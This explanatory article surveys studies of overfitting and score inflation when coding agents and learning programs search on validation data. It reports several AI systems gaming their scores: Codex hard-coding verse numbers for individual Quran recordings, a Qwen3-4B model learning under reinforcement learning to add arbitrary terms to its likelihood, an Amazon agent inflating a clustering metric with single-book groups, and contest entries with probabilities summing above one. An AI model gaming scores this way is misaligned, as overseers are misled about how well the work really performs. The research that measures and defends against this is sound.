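The Kaggle study inferred overfitting from contests that had already ended. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced it in controlled experiments. For each run, they made a new random split of the data and trained a model with each of 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They then picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy. The difference between these two models' test accuracies is the inflation caused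 by tuning on the test set.

They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on five data sets, which required training 36,000 models. CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D contain images or similar signals. The other three data sets contain language tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The table gives averages over the eight models, with accuracy figures in percentage points.

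| Data | Test examples | Inflation | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26% |

The inflation was statistically significant for every model, but it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model and data set on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 on the other two data sets. In runs with no inflation, the same settings had nearly always scored best on both validation and test data.

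The extra accuracy did not carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht's team. Models tuned on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy, and those tuned on validation data averaged 86.16%.

Run-to-run variation is a lenient standard for judging inflation, because repeating an experiment averages out random variation but not inflation, which always favours the tuned model. When every model had the same advantage, inflation hardly affected rankings. The order stayed the same on three data sets, and one pair of nearly equal models swapped places on each of the other two.

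Rankings are less reliable when only some researchers tune on the test set. On MRPC, the language models DeBERTa and RoBERTa scored 86.2% and 86.0% when tuned on the validation set. Tuning on the test set raised RoBERTa's score to 87.1%, which would have ranked it above a DeBERTa model tuned on the validation set.

Tuning can also overfit to a separate validation set. Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer (2025) call this "overtuning" and found that it is common and usually mild, but occasionally severe.

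### Why overfitting was so mild

If 30 equally good models made independent errors, the luckiest model's test accuracy would be about two standard errors above its true accuracy. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, the average overestimate was between half and one standard error on each of the five data sets. It was smaller partly because some settings really were better than others, so fewer of the choices depended on luck, and partly because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

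*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, and would have agreed this way on 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 were right on 28% of the images and all were wrong on 5%.

The difference between two models' scores depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two equally accurate models disagree in this way on 15% of 50,000 images, the difference has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. If they disagree on 38%, as they would if their errors were independent, the standard error is 0.28 points.

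Mania and colleagues also used the similarity between models to derive a stronger guarantee. With the usual union bound, the ImageNet test set can score about 257,000 typical models, fixed in advance, to within one point with 95% confidence. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. They also found high similarity in an automated, adaptive search for network designs on CIFAR-10, where the models agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. A coding agent that can rewrite the whole program may try a wider range of models, and similarity would then give less protection.

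The number of classes may also help, since Feldman and colleagues found that more classes slow overfitting in the worst case. Their best attack on ImageNet partly avoided this slowdown by starting from a good model and considering only its two most likely classes for each image, which made every label almost a yes-or-no question. An ordinary researcher is unlikely to do this by accident. But many classes can't be the whole explanation, because the Kaggle contests with yes-or-no outcomes also showed little overfitting.

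Real improvements were also large compared with the noise. On the old CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy rose from 85.6% for the weakest model in the table above to 98.4% for the strongest, while the standard error of one score is about 0.3 percentage points or less. When real improvements are that large, a search can find a better score without much luck.

Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may also unintentionally follow something like the Ladder by building only on models that clearly beat the previous best. Their experiments could not show whether this or the similarity of the models mattered more. Later experiments with research agents tested another possible explanation, that successful models can be described in few words.

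### Small gains and determined searches

The rankings were much less stable among models with nearly equal scores. In the first CIFAR-10 replication, the five best models scored between 96.9% and 97.1% on the old test set. On the new images they ranged from 91.4% to 93.0%, and the model that had been fifth came second. With only 2,000 new images, the new order isn't reliable either. An automated search often has to choose between models this close, especially near its end. The good correlation across a decade of models is no evidence that the search will choose correctly.

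Small test sets make the problem worse. A classifier with 90% accuracy on 200 test examples has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the results of Fregonara and colleagues carry over, choosing the best of 30 random settings on such a set would inflate its accuracy by one to two points. Thirty attempts is also far fewer than the 700 in Karpathy's longer autoresearch experiment. The inflation remained small when Fregonara and colleagues tried 100 settings for one model, with larger test sets, but they did not test searches that use earlier scores to choose the next setting.

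The Kaggle contests included people who learned from their scores, but many teams shared the thousands of submissions, and most teams wanted a model that would also do well on the private data. A program that keeps whatever raises the public score is not designed for that. Feldman's attack overfit even to ImageNet, which should be especially hard to overfit because it has so many images and classes.

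## Research agents checked against data they never saw

Human researchers reused CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years and overfitted them very little. A coding agent may overfit more, because it can score hundreds of models in a few days and its only instruction is usually to improve the score. In 2026, several teams had such agents search for models using one set of data, then scored the resulting models on data the agents had never seen.

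Bertran and colleagues gave Claude Opus, working as a coding agent, eight tasks:

| Task | Score | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from census answers who earns over $50,000 (Folktables) | accuracy | 50,000 people |
| Classify synthetic gene-expression data | accuracy | 20,000 cases |
| Judge whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2) | accuracy | 20,000 texts |
| Recognise small images (CIFAR-10) | accuracy | 5,000 images |
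| Recognise photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | accuracy | 25,000 images |
| Remove noise from images, as image generators do (CIFAR-100) | mean squared error | 5,000 images |
| Predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer (HH-RLHF) | log loss | 5,000 pairs |
| Predict the text of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | bits per byte | 5 million tokens |

For each task, Bertran and colleagues also kept a final test set of the same size.

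The agent used a search much like the one in autoresearch and ran it for up to several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, the validation and final test scores stayed close together throughout the search, with no sign of overfitting.

### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

One possible reason for such mild overfitting is that good models are easy to describe. A model that fits into a few words can't contain much information about individual validation examples. This is hard to test on human researchers, who can't forget what they have learned from a test set. A fresh copy of an agent, however, knows nothing about an earlier search except what its instructions contain. Bertran and colleagues used this in a four-step experiment:

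1. An "explorer" agent searches with validation scores. Every new best score marks a checkpoint.
2. A "compressor" agent reads the explorer's records and code, and describes the checkpoint's model in at most 64 or 32 tokens.
3. A "reproducer" agent receives the description and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It builds the model again.
4. The researchers score the rebuilt model on the validation data and compare it with the original.

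Some descriptions were in ordinary English, such as one for SST-2 that named a published language model and gave a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. Other descriptions used shorthand, such as "12L 768" for a network with 12 layers and a width of 768.

A rebuilt model passed if its score was no more than 5% worse than the original's. With 32 tokens, 38 of the 41 checkpoints passed, and 64 tokens gave the same total. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. Reproducers with a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint, so the descriptions carried useful information.

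Bertran and colleagues also shortened the description of one language model step by step. The explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, but a 16-token description was enough to rebuild the model with no loss of performance on the final test set. The 8-token description omitted the batch size and two other settings, and the rebuilt model scored much worse.

The 5% limit is loose for the two tasks scored by log loss. On WikiText-103, the explorer's first checkpoint scored 1.18 bits per byte, and 5% of that is 0.06, twice the total gain of Karpathy's 126-experiment session. On the preference task, the first checkpoint had a log loss of 0.672, and 5% of that is 0.034, more than the checkpoint's 0.021 advantage over predicting 50% every time. A description that passes therefore captured the large improvements but could have lost small ones.

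### How much a short description guarantees

The description-length bound turns this idea into a guarantee, but a weak one. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the bound must cover about 100,000³³ descriptions of up to 32 tokens, and with 5,000 validation examples the margin is 20 percentage points. Even if each token carried only five bits of information, the margin would be 11 points. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, and they use the token limit only as a rough measure of complexity. The guarantee applies to the rebuilt model, not the explorer's original.

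The descriptions are short partly because the two agents share so much background knowledge. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description needed by an informed but unbiased referee, who knows the field but nothing that researchers learned by reusing the test set. A modern language model doesn't meet that condition for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because its training data includes years of papers about what works on them. Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation images in half to make their validation and final test sets, so any adaptation by earlier researchers would raise both scores equally and leave no gap between them.

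The language model may also have memorised some validation examples during its own training. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this mattered: the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and very short descriptions failed. They acknowledge that these observations don't settle the question, and that data collected after the language model's training would test it more directly.

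### The one-bit Ladder

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues had a program report to the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, this one-bit version never reports a score and counts any gain, however small.

On the final test set for each of the eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed explorers that saw every score. Bertran and colleagues infer that the agent mostly chooses between clearly different strategies, so it rarely needs the exact size of a gain.

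One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee. Suppose that the explorer may try at most 50 models and must stop after 7 improvements, where the first model always counts as one. By its j-th improvement, it has learned only which of the other 49 attempts produced the remaining j − 1. The number of possibilities is

N = C(49, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 attempts out of 49. If the agent's random choices are fixed in advance, each possibility leads to one particular model, whatever the validation data contain. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply to these N models. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements gives a margin of

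√( ln(2N / (0.05/7)) / (2n) ).

With n = 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The margin only doubles when the number of possible models rises to 14 million. If the explorer had seen 50 exact accuracies, the general bound for adaptive searches would have been about 21 points. The limits of 50 models and 7 improvements must be set before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards could make the margin look smaller than it is.

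For accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the margin further, because measured accuracy varies less when nearly all answers are right. At the last CIFAR-10 checkpoint, where accuracy was 94%, it narrowed the margin from 4.7 points in either direction to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, the margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Validation and final test accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and all the differences were within the margins.

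These intervals can confirm that the last model in a search is better than the first, but they are too wide to confirm most of the small steps in between. The one-bit rule still keeps an edit that wins by luck.

The bound requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the certified intervals cover only the five classification tasks, not those scored by log loss or bits per byte. Capping the loss wouldn't help much. On the preference task, mixing each forecast with a 1% uniform share would limit the log loss to 5.3 nats, so the margin at the seventh improvement would be 4.7% of 5.3, or 0.25 nats. That is twelve times the first model's advantage over a coin toss. WikiText-103 poses a further difficulty because neighbouring tokens are not independent. For strictly proper scores, the experiment therefore gives good evidence, but no guarantee, that ordinary searches did not overfit.

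### Agents told to overfit

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise the validation score at all costs and gave them the labelled validation examples. On five tasks they shrank the validation set as well, leaving only 200 images for CIFAR-10.

The explorers trained their models on the validation examples, which caused overfitting. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the final test score. Reproducers received descriptions of up to 128 tokens, four times the shorter limit in the main experiment. They failed to come within 5% of the original validation score at all of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

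A failed rebuild is thus a useful warning. It could be especially helpful to a team that can't spare data for a final test set, because the check needs only the validation set. But the experiment is weaker evidence that short descriptions prevent overfitting. The reproducers had no validation examples, so they couldn't have copied a model trained on those examples even from a long description. Training on the answers is also a much cruder form of overfitting than gradually fitting to the validation set through repeated scoring, and a score inflated by one or two percent would pass both the 5% and the 10% limits.

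### AIRA2: the same test for every candidate

The explorers in the main experiment could not choose how to test their models. Many earlier research agents divided the training data themselves, wrote the scoring code and reported the result to the search program. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this freedom harms the agents' results.

Their work at Meta responded to a 2025 study in which Edan Toledo and colleagues had research agents compete in past Kaggle contests. Choosing each run's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Long searches could also end with worse submissions than short ones. Researchers attributed both problems to overfitting.

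The gain of 9 to 13 points from choosing by test score overstates the harm, because that choice also selects for luck on the test set. But this doesn't explain why longer searches did worse.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an agent with four safeguards:

- **One fixed split.** They divided the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. Every candidate used the same split.
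- **Hidden labels.** The agent never saw the labels of the search and selection data.
- **Outside scoring.** A separate program ran each candidate and reported only its score on the search data.
- **Separate selection data.** When the search ended, the program chose the submission by its score on the selection data, which had played no part until then.

They tested the agent on 30 contests, with three runs of 72 hours each. Their main measure was the percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of Kaggle entries that the submission beat. For comparison, they ran the same agent without the safeguards, so that it made its own splits and reported its own scores:

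| Time | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about four points. The table implies that the safeguards added 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, while the text of *AIRA2* gives 13.0 and 18.4. On either set of figures, the agent with safeguards kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, while the agent without them did not.

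Hambardzumyan and colleagues base their conclusion that the earlier "overfitting" was evaluation noise on the following comparison. They examined what would have happened if the final submissions had been chosen using the same search data that had guided the agent for 72 hours. If the agent had overfitted to those data, the submissions chosen this way should have become worse over time. Instead, they kept getting better and were nearly as good as those chosen with the separate selection data.

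Changing the split between models adds noise because the comparison is no longer paired. In the AutoStan example, giving each model its own 200 test points would increase the standard error of the difference twentyfold, from 0.0035 to 0.07. A search that keeps the best score would then often keep the model with the easiest test points, and that score would be hard to beat even with a real improvement.

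Errors in the agents' scoring code did further damage. In one contest, models had to forecast which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's program stored the outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned a log loss of exactly zero for every forecast. No model can beat that score, so a search that relied on it would have kept an ordinary model indefinitely. A simple check could have caught the error, because a log loss of zero requires a forecast of 100% for every outcome that occurred.

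"Evaluation noise" and "overfitting" are more alike than the conclusion suggests. Choosing a model that scored well because its split was easy is also selection bias, even though the model has not adapted to a fixed set of examples. The comparison without safeguards removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring all at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Only the separate selection data was tested on its own, and it made little difference.

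Checks against unseen data are still a sensible precaution, because Tedesco and Finazzi's guarantee for choosing among finished models requires data that played no part in building them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves warn that true overfitting may appear once agents have more computing power.

### Agents with very little validation data

The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had at least 5,000 examples. With much less data, an agent can overfit badly even if it can't access the final test data and isn't told to overfit.

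*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate a new model's average score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. A coding agent used the results of six models to search for the best way to choose the 32 tasks and calculate the estimate. Cross-validation scored each method by leaving out one of the six models at a time. As the agent tried 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

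The near-perfect validation score is not surprising. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, and the agent had to match only six models' averages. Many choices will match those averages by coincidence, and they may not match a seventh model's average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* varies the amount of validation data given to MIPROv2, a program that searches for better instructions for a language model. On TREC, a question-sorting task, a search with 16 validation examples found instructions that raised accuracy on new questions by 5.8 points, but its validation score overstated the gain by 5.5 points. A larger validation set raised the true gain to 11.4 points and cut the overstatement to 0.7 points. On a second task, validation scores from searches with 16 examples showed a gain of 5 points, but the instructions found were on average 1.6 points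 worse than the original, with a standard error of 0.9.

Limiting the number of rounds doesn't remove the problem, since a single choice among many candidates is enough to cause it. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, which were scored on a quick test of 15 synthetic cases, while the full benchmark had 53 cases. Near the top of the quick test's scale, better scores no longer meant better results on the full benchmark. The same was true of programs that agents wrote in a single attempt, without feedback. In one group of these, picking the program with the best quick score from a larger pool led to a worse result on the full benchmark.

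### Gaps between validation and test gains

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had three runs of 100 steps on each task, for 324 runs in all. The agents saw only validation scores. After each run, a program took the version with the best validation score and scored it once on the test data.

To compare tasks, Zou and colleagues divided most improvements by the full range of the score, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10. On this scale, the agents' average test improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average gap between validation and test improvement was 0.025 to 0.045, or 13% to 30% of the test improvement. A simple keep-or-revert loop based on autoresearch improved the test score by 0.192, almost the same as the best agent's 0.193.

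Its gap was much more serious on some tasks than on others. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into nine on which agents found improvements easily and nine on which they rarely did. The results for the keep-or-revert loop were:

| Tasks | Average test improvement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements common | 0.349 | 0.044 |
| Improvements rare | 0.035 | 0.023 |

On the harder tasks, the gap was about half as large but equaled two-thirds of the improvement. A small gain on such a task could be mostly noise, even when the search followed all the rules.

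Zou and colleagues averaged the absolute gap between validation and test improvement, so their figures don't show how much of the gap was overfitting. A run that improved more on the test data than on the validation data counts the same as one that improved less. Random differences between two finite data sets would therefore produce a positive average gap even without overfitting.

Closely matching validation and test scores also don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that sorted books into groups and scored better when the books in a group were similar. The agent raised its score by making more and smaller groups, until many groups at the finer levels contained a single book. The score would also have been high on a fresh sample of books, but the groups were useless to customers.

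### Memorised answers in Quran transcripts

The last experiment began with data that the agents could see. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) work on an app for people memorising the Quran. Their program receives an imperfect automatic transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings that contain no recitation. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that always rejects scores 2.0. The score is not a proper scoring rule, because the program makes no probability forecasts, but the loop is the same as in autoresearch.

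In the first study, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. All 258 recordings served both to develop the program and to score it. After each experiment, a report listed the failures with the expected verse numbers.

All six runs found much the same general method. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with scores between 0.062 and 0.088 and no verse numbers written into its programs. At that stage, Codex was only moderately ahead. It continued to scores between 0.005 and 0.010, largely by adding special cases for individual recordings. Its three final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers. One rule recognised the garbled words of a single transcript and returned its verse.

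Two of the Codex programs scored 0.005 and 0.006, better than the correct answers, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Beating the correct answers showed that the search had fitted peculiarities of the data, as when AutoStan beat its oracle score.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues split the recordings, using 151 for the search and 107 for a final test. They removed the expected answers from the failure reports and told both agents about the final test set. None of the new programs contained memorised verse numbers.

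| Run | Score during search | Final test score | Final test score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex still fitted its programs closely to the search data. In two runs, the final test score was about ten times as bad as the score during the search. But the extra tuning did no visible harm, since Codex did better than Claude on new recordings, excluding rejection errors. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite.

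The second Codex run shows a weakness of the score, which adds three error rates to give the loop a single number. The final test set had only two recordings without recitation, and one of the three rates depended entirely on them, so accepting one by mistake added 0.5 to the total. That error outweighed every other difference between the two agents.

The best program scored 0.079 on the final test and has since replaced the app's hand-built program, which scored 0.760. Askarbekuly and colleagues used the test scores to help choose the best program, so its score is slightly better than it should be. Choosing among a handful of programs can't explain so large a difference, although nobody had designed the older program for this particular score.

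It isn't clear which change stopped the memorising. Askarbekuly and colleagues added the final test set, withheld the expected answers, told the agents about the test, and separated the runs more strictly, all at once. Withholding the answers may have been enough, because it left the agents much less to copy. Telling them that memorised answers would not count may also have been enough. Each study had only three runs per agent, too few to separate these explanations. Askarbekuly and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with only the disclosure changed.

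## Likelihood hacking and Parameter Golf: good scores from invalid probabilities

A final test set can expose a program that has memorised answers, as it did with the Quran transcripts. But if a program's probabilities add up to more than one, it scores too well on any data, so a final test set can't expose the fault. AutoStan is vulnerable to this fault because its script averages densities that the agent's own program calculates.

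Suppose that a program reports a number g(y) for each possible outcome y, and that these numbers add up (or integrate) to M instead of 1. Dividing them by M gives a genuine forecast, g/M. If outcomes really come from a distribution q, the program's expected NLPD is

entropy of q + KL( q, g/M ) − log M

where the middle term is the KL divergence of the forecast g/M from the truth. A search can lower this total by improving the forecast, but the divergence can't fall below zero. It can also raise M, which has no limit. This is why doubling every density lowers the NLPD by log 2 without improving the forecast. Strict propriety concerns only the middle term, so it no longer determines which program scores best.

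### A language model learns to inflate its score

Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, call this fault "likelihood hacking" and found that a language model can learn it within a few steps of training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write Bayesian models in PyMC, a Python library. At each step, Qwen3-4B wrote 160 programs for each of five small data sets. Its reward was the log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the probability a program gives to the data after averaging over its prior distribution of parameter values. This score has no minus sign, so higher is better.

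Each data set consisted of three coin tosses, so only eight data sets were possible. Karwowski and colleagues could therefore estimate the probability a program gave to each of the eight and add them up. They counted a program as invalid if the log of the total was more than 0.05 away from zero, a tolerance that allows for errors in the estimates.

A sensible program might start by treating every chance of heads as equally plausible. It then gives a probability of 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences, which add up to 1. It scores −1.39 on a sequence with probability 1/4 and −2.48 on one with probability 1/12. A program that had memorised the tosses could give them a probability of 1 and score 0, which is the highest score a valid program can get because no probability exceeds 1.

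The outliers in training scored from 7 up to 20, where Karwowski and colleagues had capped the reward. A score of 7 implies a "probability" of about 1,100.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with an extra scoring term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs scoring above 0 | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

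Impossible scores stayed rare, at about one program in 330. This is a lower bound on the share of invalid programs, because an inflated score can still be negative. For example, doubling a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 gives a score of −0.69. Every five steps, Karwowski and colleagues ran the eight-way check on five to ten programs. By step 5 it had found one invalid program in each run, and the highest failure rates in any single check were 12.5% and 20%. These rates are very uncertain because each check covered so few programs. Before training, fewer than 1% of the programs from seven language models contained a recognisable exploit.

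The model's instructions listed the extra scoring term among the permitted constructs, so the model did not have to be very inventive. Such terms have legitimate uses, and some of the harmful ones had names like "regularisation", which would make them easy to overlook in a review.

The rarity of programs with invalid probabilities does little to protect a loop that keeps the best score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model using thousands of programs, most of them ordinary. But a keep-or-revert search would keep a single program that scored 7, and no program with valid probabilities could score high enough to replace it.

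This experiment had no held-out data, because the reward came from the same tosses that the programs were meant to explain. Fresh tosses would have exposed a program that had memorised the old ones, but not one that multiplies all its probabilities by 1,100, because its score on the fresh tosses would also be 7 too high.

### Three ways to break the total

Every program that scored above 3 added an arbitrary amount to the log score. Adding c multiplies g, and therefore M, by e^c.

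Some programs also counted an outcome twice, which squares its probability. For coin tosses, this lowers the score if both counts use ordinary probabilities. With three tosses of a fair coin, each of the eight sequences gets 1/64 instead of 1/8, and the total falls to 1/8. But densities can exceed one, and squaring then raises them. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the squared density integrates to 0.28/s, so counting twice inflates the total whenever s is below 0.28. Since s depends on the units, the same error could raise a program's score in kilometres and lower it in metres.

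A subtler fault is to let the forecast depend on the outcome being forecast. For each possible outcome y, the program chooses parameters θ(y) and reports the probability of y under those parameters. Each θ(y) defines a valid distribution, but the program takes only one probability from each, and these probabilities need not sum to one.

### A language in which programs cannot cheat this way

Karwowski and colleagues propose to restrict the language in which the programs are written. Their restricted language has three rules:

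1. A program must score each data point exactly once, and can't use the value for anything else until it has done so.
2. It can't add any other amount to the score.
3. It can't add two densities together without weights that sum to one.

They prove that every program in this language has M = 1, whatever its parameters. The argument follows the order in which the program scores the data. Its probability for a data set is the product

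p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

and each factor is a proper distribution for one new data point. Summing over the last point gives one, then summing over the point before it gives one again, and so on back to the first. With M = 1, the term log M disappears from the expected score, and the program with the best expected score is again the one closest to the truth.

The theorem covers only normalisation, so a program in the safe language can still overfit or describe the data badly. Karwowski and colleagues point out that numerical overflow can also make its reported score wrong.

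They turned the rules into SafeStan, a checker for Stan programs, and estimated how many existing models would pass. They collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, case studies and other public sources, and asked a language model to translate each one. Of these, 721 (62%) needed no changes or only mechanical ones, and the researchers ran both versions to confirm that the results matched. The most common problems in the rest were hand-coded mixtures and improper priors, which spread plausibility evenly over an infinite range and so have no finite total. Replacing these with a built-in command for mixtures and wide but proper priors would raise the share to a projected 79.5%.

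Some of these restrictions are unnecessary for a loop like AutoStan's. A held-out score uses the posterior distribution, and an improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior and valid forecasts. Hand-coded mixtures can also be valid. The checker might well reject the mixture that helped AutoStan handle outliers, although a mixture is a sound way to model them.

The practical tests of the checkers were small. A simpler checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program, but the researchers had picked the 20 from the highest-scoring programs, nearly all of which relied on the same fault. In a further training run of 4,800 programs, the SafeStan checks penalised eight, five of them only because a comment contained the forbidden term. In another run, a language model judge flagged five of 9,203 programs, but two of those kept their reward because its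 confidence was too low.

### Parameter Golf and its accepted progress

OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Participants trained a small language model for at most ten minutes on eight powerful processors. The model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and the score was bits per byte on a fixed validation set of 50,000 web documents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* counts more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, and most submitters mentioned using coding agents. All entries were public, so each participant or agent could start from the best one so far, and together they carried out one large adaptive search.

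In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) traced the best verified score from 1.2244 at the start to 1.058 at the deadline, a 13.6% reduction. OpenAI later accepted an entry from the following day that scored 1.057. One early improvement lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. The original script cut the text into blocks and scored each separately, so the model had little or no earlier text to use in predicting the first tokens of a block. Overlapping the blocks gave each token at least 960 tokens of context. Participants also stored each of the model's weights in six bits instead of eight and used the saved space for extra layers.

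According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and repeated training runs had to show the improvement at a significance level of 1%. This is much stricter than AutoStan's rule, which accepts any improvement. But repeating the runs accounts only for random variation in training, so it can't reveal a fault that all the runs share.

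Paudel and Sheshappanavar also tried to find out which techniques had helped, by comparing the average scores of entries with and without each of 84 techniques. Across 1,430 entries, those that used GPTQ, a careful method for rounding a model's weights, scored 0.155 better than the rest. Much of the difference was due to timing, since the entries without GPTQ included most of the weak early ones. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with GPTQ did slightly worse than those without it, and the apparent gains from most other techniques shrank to almost nothing.

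GPTQ may still be useful. Most of the strong entries used it, and those that didn't may have had some other advantage. Only training the same model with and without it would show whether it helps.

The main exception was n-gram backoff, which predicts the next token from what followed the same few tokens earlier. Among the 429 strong entries, those that used it still scored 0.080 better than the others. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it helped even competitive models, but the scores behind this result are doubtful. The other strong entries averaged less than 1.10 by definition, so those with n-gram backoff averaged less than 1.02, which is better than the best score OpenAI ever verified. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks but kept those between 0.9 and 1.058, although participants had reported most of the scores themselves and the organisers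 had already rejected many n-gram entries.

### Why the organisers rejected near-zero scores

The entries that OpenAI listed as open on 27 March included two with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the second score, a million bytes of web text would compress to about a third of a bit. In early April, *Unofficial* (Maine, 2026), a dashboard of the contest, reported that caches with scores below 0.5 dominated the top 33 or so places and that the organisers had closed many of these entries.

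Unlike the coin-toss programs' scores, none of these scores crossed an exact limit. Bits per byte can't be negative for a valid model, and these scores were all positive, so the organisers and participants had to study the code to find out what was wrong.

The contest began without complete rules on this point. leon2k2k2k, in *Parameter Golf*, a participant's history of the contest, lists four conditions that the community worked out along the way:

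1. A forecast may depend only on earlier text.
2. Its probabilities must add up to one.
3. A program must score a piece of text before it learns from it.
4. It must score each token exactly once.

RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) broke the first two. It combined a neural network with a cache, a table of the tokens that had followed each sequence so far. The network alone scored 1.127, and the combination scored 0.1003. An organiser closed the entry because such caches "do not renormalize correctly" and look ahead to the next token when mixing the two forecasts.

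A program that uses the answer to choose between forecasts can report probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In a simplified example, the network gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, while the cache gives them 90% and 10%. Any mixture with weights fixed in advance adds up to 100%. But if the program picks whichever forecast gave the answer more probability, it reports 90% when the answer is "yes" and 50% when it is "no", a total of 140%.

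When the outcomes are tokens from a fixed list, a scoring script can prevent invalid probabilities from earning good scores. It can require a probability for every token in the list before it reveals the next token, check that the probabilities sum to 1, and look up the correct token's probability itself. This would not work for an arbitrary density, which has infinitely many values to check, so a restricted language is more useful there.

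### The byte mixtures

The claimed scores of a later group of entries were between 0.90 and 1.014. These entries mixed a network, which forecasts tokens, with PPM-D, a classical compression method that forecasts single bytes. To combine the two, they converted each token's probability p into byte probabilities by giving each of the token's n bytes the n-th root of p, so that the product was still p.

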